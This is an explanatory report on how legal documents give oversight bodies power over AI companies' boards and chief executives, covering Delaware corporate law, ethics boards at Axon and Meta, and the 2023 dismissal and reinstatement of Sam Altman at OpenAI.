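# Who can appoint and dismiss the leaders of AI companies: how oversight mandates are written

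## How control over a company's leaders is written down

Some AI companies have given a separate body legal powers over their board of directors. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this body is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Both companies present the arrangement as a way to protect their mission, on the view that investors' interest in profit is not enough to guide a technology with large effects on everyone else.

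An oversight body's authority depends first on its mandate, the full set of purposes, duties, powers and limits that legal documents give it. The mandate specifies who can appoint and dismiss the directors, who vote on the company's largest decisions. It may also specify who can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Company law covers whatever the documents leave out. For both companies, that is mainly the law of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate.

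### The chain from stockholders to staff

In a Delaware corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The directors, acting as a board, choose the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive hires and manages everyone else. Anthropic described the same default in 2023 when explaining why it wanted to depart from it.

A Delaware company's board gets its authority from section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law. The board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. The board acts by vote, so no director has this authority alone. Unless the certificate or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set other numbers, a majority of all directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides.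 On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a decision. The certificate may also give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of the directors does not always control the board.

Section 142 covers officers, the executives who hold formal posts in the company. It lets the bylaws or the board determine how officers are chosen, and it mentions their removal without specifying who may remove them. The board's power to dismiss a chief executive therefore comes mainly from its general authority under section 141(a), and bylaws often confirm it.

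Many chief executives are also directors. The board can dismiss them from the executive job but not from the board, because directors cannot remove a fellow director. The Delaware Court of Chancery repeated this rule in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Dismissed chief executives can therefore stay on the board and vote unless they resign, the stockholders remove them, or the company's documents tie the seat to the job.

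### Removal with and without cause

Section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares that can vote in a director election remove one director or the whole board "with or without cause", so they need not give a reason. The section does not define cause, but lawyers generally use the word for serious fault in office, such as fraud or neglect of duty, and not for a disagreement over policy. If stockholders can remove directors only for cause, they need a reason that would survive a lawsuit, and they probably could not remove a director for a defensible but unwelcome decision about safety.

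The general rule has two exceptions. The first applies to classified boards, whose directors serve staggered terms. Stockholders can remove these directors early only for cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If the board is divided into three equal classes, only a third of the seats come up for election each year, so stockholders need two annual meetings to replace a majority. The second exception applies to companies with cumulative voting, which lets a stockholder put all of their votes on one candidate. At these companies, a minority large enough to elect a director this way can block that director's removal without cause, unless the majority is removing the entire board.

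Companies have tried to further narrow stockholders' power to remove directors, but restrictions in their governing documents are not always enforceable. In the *VAALCO* case, which the law firm Olshan describes, the Court of Chancery upheld stockholders' right to remove directors without cause even though the company's certificate contained a provision to the contrary. In 2017 the court struck down a bylaw that required a two-thirds stockholder vote for removal, as Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Strikes Bylaw Requiring Two Thirds Stockholder Vote to Remove Director* reports.

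Section 141(k) also has a rule that matters a good deal to oversight bodies. If the certificate gives a class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only holders of that class vote on removing those directors without cause, however many shares other stockholders hold. The rule does not by itself protect those directors from removal for cause by the wider body of stockholders.

### Why replacing directors is not dismissing the chief executive

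A stockholder with enough votes to replace the entire board still cannot, by default, dismiss the chief executive. In 2014, John Gorman tried to remove Gary Salamone, the chief executive of Westech Capital Corp., a financial company in Texas. Gorman could vote a majority of the company's stock. Normally he would have elected friendly directors to dismiss Salamone, but a voting agreement prevented him from electing a majority of the board, according to *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note on the case by the law firm Hodgson Russ. He instead used his votes to adopt a bylaw that let stockholders remove any officer, with or without cause, and required the board to carry out the removal immediately. Gorman then declared Salamone removed and himself chief executive.

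In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Noble (2015) ruled for the Court of Chancery that a bylaw letting stockholders dismiss and replace officers was invalid. He reasoned that bylaws may fix the procedure by which a board decides but may not make substantive business decisions for it, such as who runs the company. He also saw a conflict of duties, since directors might have to carry out a dismissal that they believed would harm the company. A footnote adds that stockholders and the board could keep replacing each other's chosen officer indefinitely. Noble wrote that a majority stockholder who wants a new chief executive should use his votes "to reconstitute the board".

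The stockholder must therefore take two steps to change the chief executive. It removes directors and elects others, and the new board then votes on the chief executive. The new directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, so they cannot simply follow the wishes of whoever elected them. They may investigate first, listen to the chief executive and decide to keep him. An oversight body in the stockholder's position still has great influence over the result, because it can elect people whose judgement it trusts and, if it can remove directors without cause, replace those who disappoint it. But it needs control of a majority of seats and candidates willing to serve, and the chief executive continues to run the company in the meantime. A body that elects only one of five directors can take part in the board's discussions through that director but cannot force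 a change of chief executive.

A company can give an oversight body direct power to dismiss its officers. Section 141(a) allows the certificate to assign the board's powers to someone else, and Hodgson Russ advises parties who want a stockholder to have this power to state it expressly in the certificate. Under section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, a company may also contract with its stockholders to take or avoid specified actions, or to obtain a named person's consent first, as long as the contract does not contradict the certificate. The Gorman ruling concerns the default and the limits of bylaws, so it does not prevent a company from granting a direct power of dismissal.

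Directors who have the votes to remove an officer can still fail if they mislead other directors about the meeting. At Altumind, a private consulting company, three of the five directors voted in March 2025 to remove the other two from their posts as officers. The bylaws allowed a board majority to do this "at any time", but the notice of the meeting did not mention removal and proposed a larger role and better pay for one of the two men. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, Will (2025) found that the notice met the bylaws but misled fellow directors, and held that both men remained officers. The majority argued that the two could not have blocked the vote anyway. Will rejected this because all directors are owed fair notice of a special meeting, since they might persuade the others. Delaware's Supreme Court has not required a board to announce particular agenda items before a regular meeting, so how quickly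 and quietly a board can act can depend on when its regular meetings are held.

### What directors must weigh

Directors' duties also vary by type of organisation, which affects the grounds on which they may keep or dismiss a chief executive. In an ordinary corporation, they must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders and may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

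A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose certificate names at least one specific public benefit. Section 365(a), in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires its board to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The Court of Chancery first applied this rule to a sale of control in a written decision, *Drakes Landing*, on 29 July 2026 (summarised in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera, 2026). MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price when they sell control, but the court held that this duty does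 not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the others named in section 365(a).

The court did not have to decide what happens when directors balance competing interests badly, because the stockholders had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent and had complained only about the price. Section 365(b) makes a claim of bad balancing hard to win anyway, because it protects a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. A board could therefore lawfully dismiss a profitable chief executive who endangered the company's stated public benefit, or keep that executive with about as little legal risk. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over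 the balance. Anthropic said it added its trust partly because the corporate form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that its directors owe their duties to the purposes of the charity. They therefore have no investors' returns to weigh against the mission. There may also be nobody who can vote them out. Delaware allows a nonprofit to have voting members, but in many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their successors. When a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, the two boards have different duties even if the same people sit on both.

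### Votes without money

Delaware law lets a company separate votes from financial claims, which investors usually expect a share to combine. The certificate of incorporation can create several classes of stock and state the powers of each, and under section 141(d) it can give one class the right to elect one or more directors. Suppose a company with five directors has a million common shares and one special share, which elects three of the directors but carries no claim on the profits. The holder of the special share chooses a majority of the board, and the common shareholders elect the other two directors. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T share both work this way.

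The separation removes one motive for favouring profit over the mission. It does not give the holder a motive to use the votes, and the holder loses no money by leaving them unused.

### Where a mandate can sit

An oversight body's powers can be spread over several documents, which differ in how easily outsiders can read them and in who can rewrite them.

| Document | Open to the public? | Who can change it |
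|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Yes, the company files it with the state | Normally the board and the stockholders together; a share class generally gets its own vote on changes that harm its rights |
| Bylaws | Often not at a private company; listed companies disclose them | The stockholders, and also the board if the certificate allows it |
| Agreement with stockholders | Often private | The parties to it |
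| Trust agreement | Private unless someone publishes it | Whoever its own terms name |
| Agreement with a regulator | Depends on the regulator and the company | Normally both sides together |
| Board resolution | Rarely; companies keep it with the board's minutes | The board, by a later vote |
| Company policy | If the company chooses to publish it | The managers or the board, whichever adopted it |

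The certificate of incorporation outranks the bylaws, and both outrank resolutions and policies. Under section 102, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a company may put into its certificate anything that it could put into its bylaws, and the certificate may require larger majorities than the statute does. So when a company puts a promise in a weaker document, it has often chosen to do so, either for convenience or to keep the promise easy to change. For example, the board can set up a safety committee by resolution and delegate nearly all of its own powers to it, then take them back at the next meeting.

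Anthropic's mandate is spread across several documents. As the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023, the certificate of incorporation held the right to elect directors, the trust agreement governed the trustees, and a further agreement gave the trustees access to company information. The same amendment rules covered all of these documents and let a large enough majority of stockholders change them without the trustees' consent. The certificate was on file with the state, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* noted that the trust agreement was still not public in 2025. OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 added another type of document, undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

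Even a public certificate may not fully describe a power. Section 102(d) lets most of a certificate's provisions depend on outside facts, including a decision by another person or body, provided that the certificate clearly states how those facts affect the provisions. For example, a certificate may state the effect of a decision by the trustees, while only the trust agreement specifies how many trustees must agree to it.

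## What an oversight mandate has to specify

An oversight body can choose most of a company's directors and still lose a dispute over who runs the company if its mandate leaves open questions that the other side can answer in its own favour. A usable mandate has to specify at least nine things.

| Matter | Question to settle | What can go wrong without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and ranking of duties | What is the body for, and which aim comes first when two conflict? | Members can defend opposite decisions from the same text |
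| Members of the body | Who appoints and removes them, and how long do they serve? | The company can fill the body with people who will not oppose it |
| Appointment of directors | How many seats does the body fill, and who fills a vacancy? | One resignation can cost the body its majority |
| Removal of directors | Who votes, by what majority and on what grounds? | A director can keep the seat while lawyers argue about cause |
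| Dismissal of the chief executive | Does the board decide, or the body, or can either? | Two groups can each claim the decision |
| Approvals | Which decisions must wait for the body's consent? | The body hears of a decision after the company has acted |
| Information and staff | What can the body demand to see, and who works for it? | Its members know only what the managers tell them |
| Amendment | Who can change the mandate, and by what vote? | The people it restrains can rewrite it |
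| Enforcement | Who can go to court over a breach? | A breach may have no consequence |

Drafters can easily forget to rank duties because the goals in most statements of purpose seem compatible. Suppose a nonprofit exists both to reduce the dangers of AI and to keep the company it controls financially healthy, and a profitable model then fails a safety test. Members who want to release the model and members who want to stop it can both cite the nonprofit's purposes. A ranking would settle their disagreement, but the company's directors would still have the duties that company law gives them. If the founders want the directors to follow the same ranking, they need to add separate terms to the company's certificate, as far as the law allows.

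The body's first members matter a good deal because they often choose the later ones. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should often appoint the first members, and that the body is more independent if it then appoints their successors. They also want removal to require a special majority and a special reason, and a member's decision on a substantive question should never count as such a reason. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. Both sit on the board that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, so they are recommending a body similar to their own.

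A rule that overseers can be removed only for cause protects them from the company, but giving the company's directors the same protection would weaken the overseers. A mandate meant to give overseers real control would therefore make them hard to remove and the directors they elect easy to remove. However, overseers whom nobody can readily remove may neglect their work. Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful ethics board would itself need oversight, but they leave open who should provide it.

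Voting rules can matter as much as the grounds for removal. Suppose an oversight body has five seats and needs a two-thirds vote to remove a director. If the rule counts all five seats, removal takes four votes, so one empty seat forces the remaining members to be unanimous and two make removal impossible. If the rule counts only the members present and three make a quorum, two people can remove a director. Schuett and colleagues warn that setting a majority or quorum too high can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board which can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

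An oversight body outside the company also starts with only public sources and whatever the company chooses to share. Managers can withhold a document, send it late or bury it in a long file. Schuett and colleagues advise such bodies to compare several sources, since managers' reports may be too favourable and whistleblowers' reports too negative. Part-time members may not have time to do this, so a right to information is more useful if the body can also pay its own staff and outside experts.

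The amendment clause has to apply to itself as well as to the rest of the mandate. Otherwise the company can first make amendments easier and then change everything else.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose that Larkfield AI, an invented company, has seven directors. A nonprofit chooses four, and investors elect the other three, including the chief executive. Larkfield has published only one sentence about the arrangement: "the nonprofit retains control and oversight".

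The chief executive releases a model before the safety team has finished testing it, and the nonprofit's board wants her dismissed. Three of the four directors it chose for the company's board agree. The fourth thinks dismissing her would do more harm than the release did, so he votes with the investors' three directors, one of whom is the chief executive. The motion fails by three votes to four.

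Her lawyers would probably argue that "control" means the power to choose a majority of the board. On that reading she keeps her job, because the board has voted and the nonprofit has no vote of its own. The nonprofit can try to replace the fourth director and ask for a second vote, but only if it is allowed to remove him without cause, since all he has done is disagree.

A nonprofit's power to dismiss the head of a company belongs in the company's certificate of incorporation, and a sentence in a public announcement is probably no substitute. If the nonprofit argued that control over the company includes control over who runs it, its board might vote to dismiss the company's head and tell the staff that she had left. She could refuse to leave, and the staff and the company's bank would have to guess whose instructions were valid until a court decided.

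A third reading takes "oversight" to mean that the board's most important decisions need the nonprofit's consent. The nonprofit could then block a dismissal or the choice of a successor, but it could not use its consent right to remove a chief executive whom the board wanted to keep.

On the weakest reading, "oversight" means a right to receive reports and comment on them, and "control" means the four seats the nonprofit filled when the company was founded. The nonprofit can ask for an explanation and publish its objections. The word "retains" fits this reading fairly well, since it refers to an earlier arrangement that the sentence does not describe. If the remaining directors fill vacancies themselves, the nonprofit could lose its majority as the first four directors leave.

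The results change if the board wants to dismiss the chief executive and the nonprofit wants to keep her. Suppose two of the nonprofit's directors join the two investor directors who are not executives and vote, four to three, to dismiss her. A consent right, which did not help the nonprofit in the first dispute, now lets it block the dismissal. A direct power to dismiss may not help, because it does not obviously include a power to reinstate. If the nonprofit can act only through elections, she stays dismissed unless it changes the board and the new directors reappoint her.

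Larkfield could have avoided both disputes with a page of plain text. The clauses below let either the board or the nonprofit dismiss the chief executive, though other arrangements are possible.

1. The nonprofit alone elects four of the seven directors and fills every vacancy in those four seats. No employee of the company may hold one of them.
2. The nonprofit may remove any of these four directors at any time, without giving a reason, by a majority of all the members of its own board.
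3. The company's board appoints the chief executive and may dismiss him or her at any time. Either decision needs the votes of four directors. The chief executive does not vote on it.
4. The nonprofit may also dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason, by a majority of all the members of its own board, at a meeting whose notice named the proposal.
5. After a dismissal by the nonprofit, the company's board appoints an interim chief executive within two days. For two years, nobody may reappoint the dismissed person without the nonprofit's written consent.
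6. A chief executive who loses the post leaves the company's board at the same moment.
7. The nonprofit may not block a dismissal by the company's board.
8. These clauses form part of the certificate of incorporation and prevail over every other company document. Any change to them, including to this clause, needs the nonprofit's written consent.
9. The nonprofit may ask a court to enforce these clauses, and the company pays its reasonable legal costs.

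The first clause would rely on a special class of shares. It also keeps the chief executive out of the nonprofit's four seats, because otherwise the nonprofit might have only three directors who could judge her independently. The fifth clause is meant to prevent the cycle of replacements that Noble described in the Gorman ruling. The seventh explicitly rules out the consent reading, so that nobody can later interpret "oversight" that way.

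Investors might well object to the fourth clause because it would let the nonprofit dismiss a chief executive whom all seven directors support, even though the directors probably know the business better. Investors could ask for a larger majority in the nonprofit, or ask to replace the fourth and fifth clauses with a statement that the nonprofit acts only through the directors it elects. The nonprofit would then have less power, but the extent of that power would be clear to everyone.

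### Boards that can only advise

Many technology companies have set up ethics boards that resemble oversight bodies but cannot choose directors. Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They break its design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They mention a right to appoint company directors only as an idea for later research. Without that right, an ethics board has to persuade the people who hold power, some of whom a controlling body could replace.

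An ethics board's legal structure largely determines whether its decisions can bind the company. If the board is a team or committee of employees, senior managers can disband it. An outside board can sign a contract in which the company agrees to follow its decisions, but the worst legal consequence of a breach is contractual liability. The contract may also let the company's directors override a decision, for example if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers. Members of other boards could publish their advice or resign in protest, and hope that employees, shareholders or the press would take up the matter.

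In 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Two of the appointments were controversial and led to petitions inside the company, and one member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly over the way Google had set up the council. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything. Its failure is therefore evidence about the choice of first members, but not much evidence about advisory powers.

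Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, is a better test. Its AI ethics board worked for about three years and had some influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial in which police would have used Taser-armed drones only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also proposed controls.

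On 2 June 2022 Axon announced a much larger plan to place such drones in schools and other public places as a defence against mass shootings. The board had studied the drone project for more than a year without considering that use, according to The Markup (2023). Before the announcement, members had asked the company to hold back, and they wrote that the announcement bypassed Axon's commitment to consult them. Nine members resigned four days later. They had always understood that they were "advisory only", and resigning was their last means of pressure.

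Axon halted its Taser drone project after nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations appear to have had some effect, but members can resign only once. Later in 2022, Axon set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began a trial of facial recognition on body cameras in partnership with Axon, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Barry Friedman, a former chair of the old board, objected that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting, Sentinel Colorado reported. His board had led Axon to set the technology aside in 2019, but it had no power to hold the company to that decision.

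Meta's Oversight Board has more legal protection than either of these bodies. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice. A committee of the board proposes new members, though Meta appoints the trustees. The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). It can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post. On policy it can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer but may reject. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and state that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That share is the board's own count, and it may count minor adjustments the same as major policy changes.

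The board has had much less influence over decisions Meta considers central to its business. When Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without asking the board, a coalition of campaign groups called on the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. In September 2026 Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards ending its professional fact-checking there. The board objected but could only urge Meta to keep the fact-checkers, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* reports.

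The board also depends on Meta for money. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding for 2026, might stop paying after 2028 and had been sending it fewer cases. Tech Brew (2026) repeated the report in April and added that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option. In May the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced new money to secure its work through 2028. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Quartz (2026) puts Meta's 2024 commitment at at least $30 million a year for three years. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta can decide not to renew the funding, which gives members who want the board to continue a reason to consider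 how Meta will react to their rulings.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for wrongly removing the accounts of activists who oppose some of President Trump's policies. The board wrote that it "remains unclear" why Meta's election safeguards had not led to a faster correction, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The board has also been looking for work beyond Meta. In July it published a study of free expression in leading AI models. Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) described the study as an attempt to extend the board's influence. In October the board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

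None of these three boards could have dismissed a chief executive or elected a director. Meta's board comes closest to an oversight body because its rulings bind the company, but each ruling applies to only one post.

### Precise triggers and discretion

Drafters also have to decide how precisely to define when an oversight body may or must act. Suppose a mandate requires the nonprofit's approval before the company releases any model that scores above 50 on a test of help with biological weapons. Everyone can check the score, so it is clear when a chief executive has broken the rule. But managers could run the test under conditions that produce a 48, or call the release a limited preview. The rule could also miss a model that scores 5 on this test but is dangerous because it can break into computer networks.

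Axon's board had a version of the second problem, because it voted on one use of the drones and the company announced another. A trigger can also be too narrow about time or probability. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal law, which he attributes to Anthropic, for letting the government halt a model only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". He doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly qualify. Wiblin opposes the draft, and it concerns a government's power, but the same argument would apply to a nonprofit's mandate that allowed it to intervene only against an "imminent" danger.

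Wide discretion avoids these gaps but may leave outsiders with nothing to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Between February and August 2025, xAI loosened several of its commitments by changing "would" to "may". Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its policy but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the next, which makes it harder for outsiders to ask whether the responsible body met and what it decided.

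The companies have a reasonable argument for flexibility. Nobody yet knows which precautions will work best, and a rigid promise made too early can push people to distort a risk assessment to keep the promise. Stelling and colleagues take this argument seriously. They conclude that the policies suit internal learning better than external accountability, and note that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

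Findings about safety policies apply only partly to oversight mandates, because a company writes a safety policy for itself and its managers keep whatever discretion the text allows. A mandate can give that discretion to someone else. "The company may pause development" and "the nonprofit may dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason" both use the word "may", but the first commits the company to nothing and the second restrains it a great deal. So for the most serious powers, such as removing directors, wording that gives the oversight body broad discretion is usually safer than a list of permitted grounds, which the chief executive's lawyers could contest one by one.

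An oversight body with discretion may never use it. Its members may be short of time or information, or they may dislike conflict with people they meet every month. Each year without an intervention probably also makes the first intervention look more extreme. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight bodies to have a duty to act as well as a defined remit, but a duty to reach a particular result would bring back the problems of precise rules.

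A mandate can reduce the problem by fixing the procedure but not the outcome. For example, it could require the nonprofit's board to meet within three days whenever a safety test crosses a stated limit or any two members ask. The members would hear from the head of safety without the chief executive present, then vote on whether to intervene and record their reasons, even if they decide to do nothing. The board would keep its general power to remove directors at all times, so a chief executive could not escape it by keeping a test score just short of the limit. Because managers might still hide the test result, the right to call a meeting should not depend on the test alone.

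## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit is the only oversight body that has dismissed the chief executive of a leading AI company. Its board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. In June of that year, Altman had described the board's power as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, 2023).

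### What the documents allowed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. In a post that year, OpenAI said the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, which by then employed most of the staff. A corporate chart from late 2022 that Fortune (2023) reviewed showed a similar arrangement, in which the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

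In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six directors, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Three were executives: Altman, chairman and president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

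The board's authority came from the nonprofit's bylaws, which California's attorney general received with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). OpenAI may have amended them before 2023, but the 2017 version let the board remove any officer "with or without cause". The nonprofit had no stockholders, and the bylaws made the directors its only members, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to remove them with or without cause.

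The bylaws also let the directors act quickly and in secret. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, which would have warned Altman and Brockman. But a majority of the members could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or notice, so four of the six could first remove the other two from the board. The board could also act without a meeting if every director agreed in writing, so the remaining four could then dismiss the chief executive the same way. This route avoided the problem in the Altumind case, where misleading notice of a meeting undid the removal of two officers.

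Sutskever's support was essential on any route. Without him, the three outside directors could neither form a quorum nor outvote the three executives.

The documents had at least two weak points. First, the nonprofit's original certificate of incorporation stated that it would have no members, while the bylaws gave members the power to remove directors. A certificate outranks bylaws, so a lawyer might have questioned the removal of Altman and Brockman as directors, unless OpenAI had corrected the mismatch by then. Second, the clause on removing officers covered only the nonprofit's officers, but Altman also ran the for-profit company, and the board's power over that job depended on the for-profit's own agreements. Neither point seems to have mattered, because the dispute that followed was not a legal one.

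### From 17 to 21 November

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave the company and the board. The directors said that, after a "deliberative review process", they had found he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair of the board but was supposed to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive.

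He resigned the same day. Three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). One investor told Fortune that the board had not informed investors beforehand.

Altman and Brockman soon started calling employees. McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports of the two telling staff, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman also kept in touch with Murati. In texts that became a trial exhibit, he asked her whether things were going in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Murati worked to bring Altman and Brockman back while she was interim chief executive. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

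Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter in which they called on the board to resign and reinstate Altman, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft. More than 750 people eventually signed it, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. That was roughly 94% of the workforce, which Good Morning America put at about 800. Sutskever, whose vote had been needed to dismiss Altman, signed the letter three days after the dismissal was announced.

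The employees also stood to lose money, because they had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. TIME wrote that the dismissal seemed likely to destroy OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion. It is hard to tell how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their shares, or because they feared that the company would collapse. Microsoft's offer gave all of them a safe way to leave.

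On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In a message to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee and that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort had failed.

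Under the bylaws, neither the employees nor Microsoft could force the directors out. The old board could be replaced only if its members agreed to give up seats, which probably gave them some bargaining power. One of the four who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back at first, and the new board promised an independent review.

### The independent review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the full report.

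WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

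WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are consistent, because a board that can dismiss without cause may remove a leader whose conduct does not require it. The second finding concerns whether the board chose well and does not affect its right to choose.

Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had an interest in its result. They had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened that deal. Their interest is a reason to be careful with the conclusion in Altman's favour, but it makes the findings that favour the old directors, on the accuracy of their statement and the extent of their discretion, rather more credible.

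After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, elected three new directors and returned Altman to the board. It also set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that she had worried the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

### What witnesses told the court in 2026

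Altman's critics gave a much fuller account under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but jurors had already heard from several of the people involved in Altman's dismissal.

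Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had also written a 52-page memo to the independent directors. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another, according to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025). Sutskever answered "Termination" when a lawyer asked him what action he had thought appropriate.

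Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour and said that no single act had led to the dismissal. The board had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, and she found out from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

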